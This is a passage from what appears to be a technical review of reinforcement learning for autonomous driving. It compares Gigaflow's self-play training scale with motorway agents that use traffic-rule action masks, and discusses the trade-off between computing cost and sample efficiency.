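Nearly all of this gap must come from differences between the experiments other than blocked actions. The unrestricted agents in the same two motorway experiments needed only 800,000 and 3 million steps, three to four times as many as the restricted ones. Gigaflow used more than 300,000 times as many steps as either unrestricted agent.

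The tasks differ. The motorway agents chose speeds or lane changes, while conventional controllers handled the car. They drove on one kind of road, among cars that followed fixed rules or recorded paths. Gigaflow's policy controls the car directly and has to handle junctions, roundabouts and blocked roads among drivers whose behaviour changes as it learns.

The steps also differ. In self-play, each car's decision counts as a separate step, so a world with 150 cars produces 150 steps at a time, many of them nearly identical. One lane change by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's agent takes two seconds, while Gigaflow's policy makes a decision every 0.3 seconds.

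Finally, the motorway figures show when learning levelled off, whereas Gigaflow's total covers the whole run, including the hundreds of billions of steps that went into rare and difficult situations.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeated shorter versions of their training without features such as movement noise and randomised rewards, but they did not try adding a traffic-rule mask. Neither did Sisask and colleagues or Wu and colleagues. The three groups' results show that a policy can score well without a mask, but not whether a masked policy would have learned faster or driven better. Finding out would require training at this scale both with and without a mask.

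### When experience is cheap

Gigaflow gives up some sample efficiency to save computing time. Its training program discards about 80% of its steps because their estimated advantage is close to zero and they would hardly change the policy. This more than doubled the training speed, from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second, and also produced a better policy. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that computing time matters more than sample efficiency when simulation is fast.

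Each Gigaflow step takes less than a microsecond on average. A rule check that cut the number of steps to a third would therefore shorten training only if it added less than about 1.7 microseconds per step. The set-based check in the motorway experiment added more than five seconds per step, so checking a third of a trillion steps would take over 50,000 years on a single computer. Simple formulas, such as De Cooman and colleagues' speed limit, might be fast enough.

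The possible savings are also small. The Gigaflow run cost under $8,000 and took less than ten days, so even a check that took no time and removed two thirds of the steps would save only about $5,000 and less than a week. An engineer could easily spend more than that writing and testing the rules, so at this scale a mask would be worthwhile only if it produced a better driver.

Sample efficiency matters again when each step takes longer. When Rowe and colleagues moved from object lists to images, they had to find a method that needed less computation than reinforcement learning, even though their simulated world was made of boxes. Photorealistic simulation is slower still. At the resolution they tested, HUGSIM renders images about 1,000 times more slowly than Gigapixel. On a real road, one car would need 9,500 years to complete a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds.
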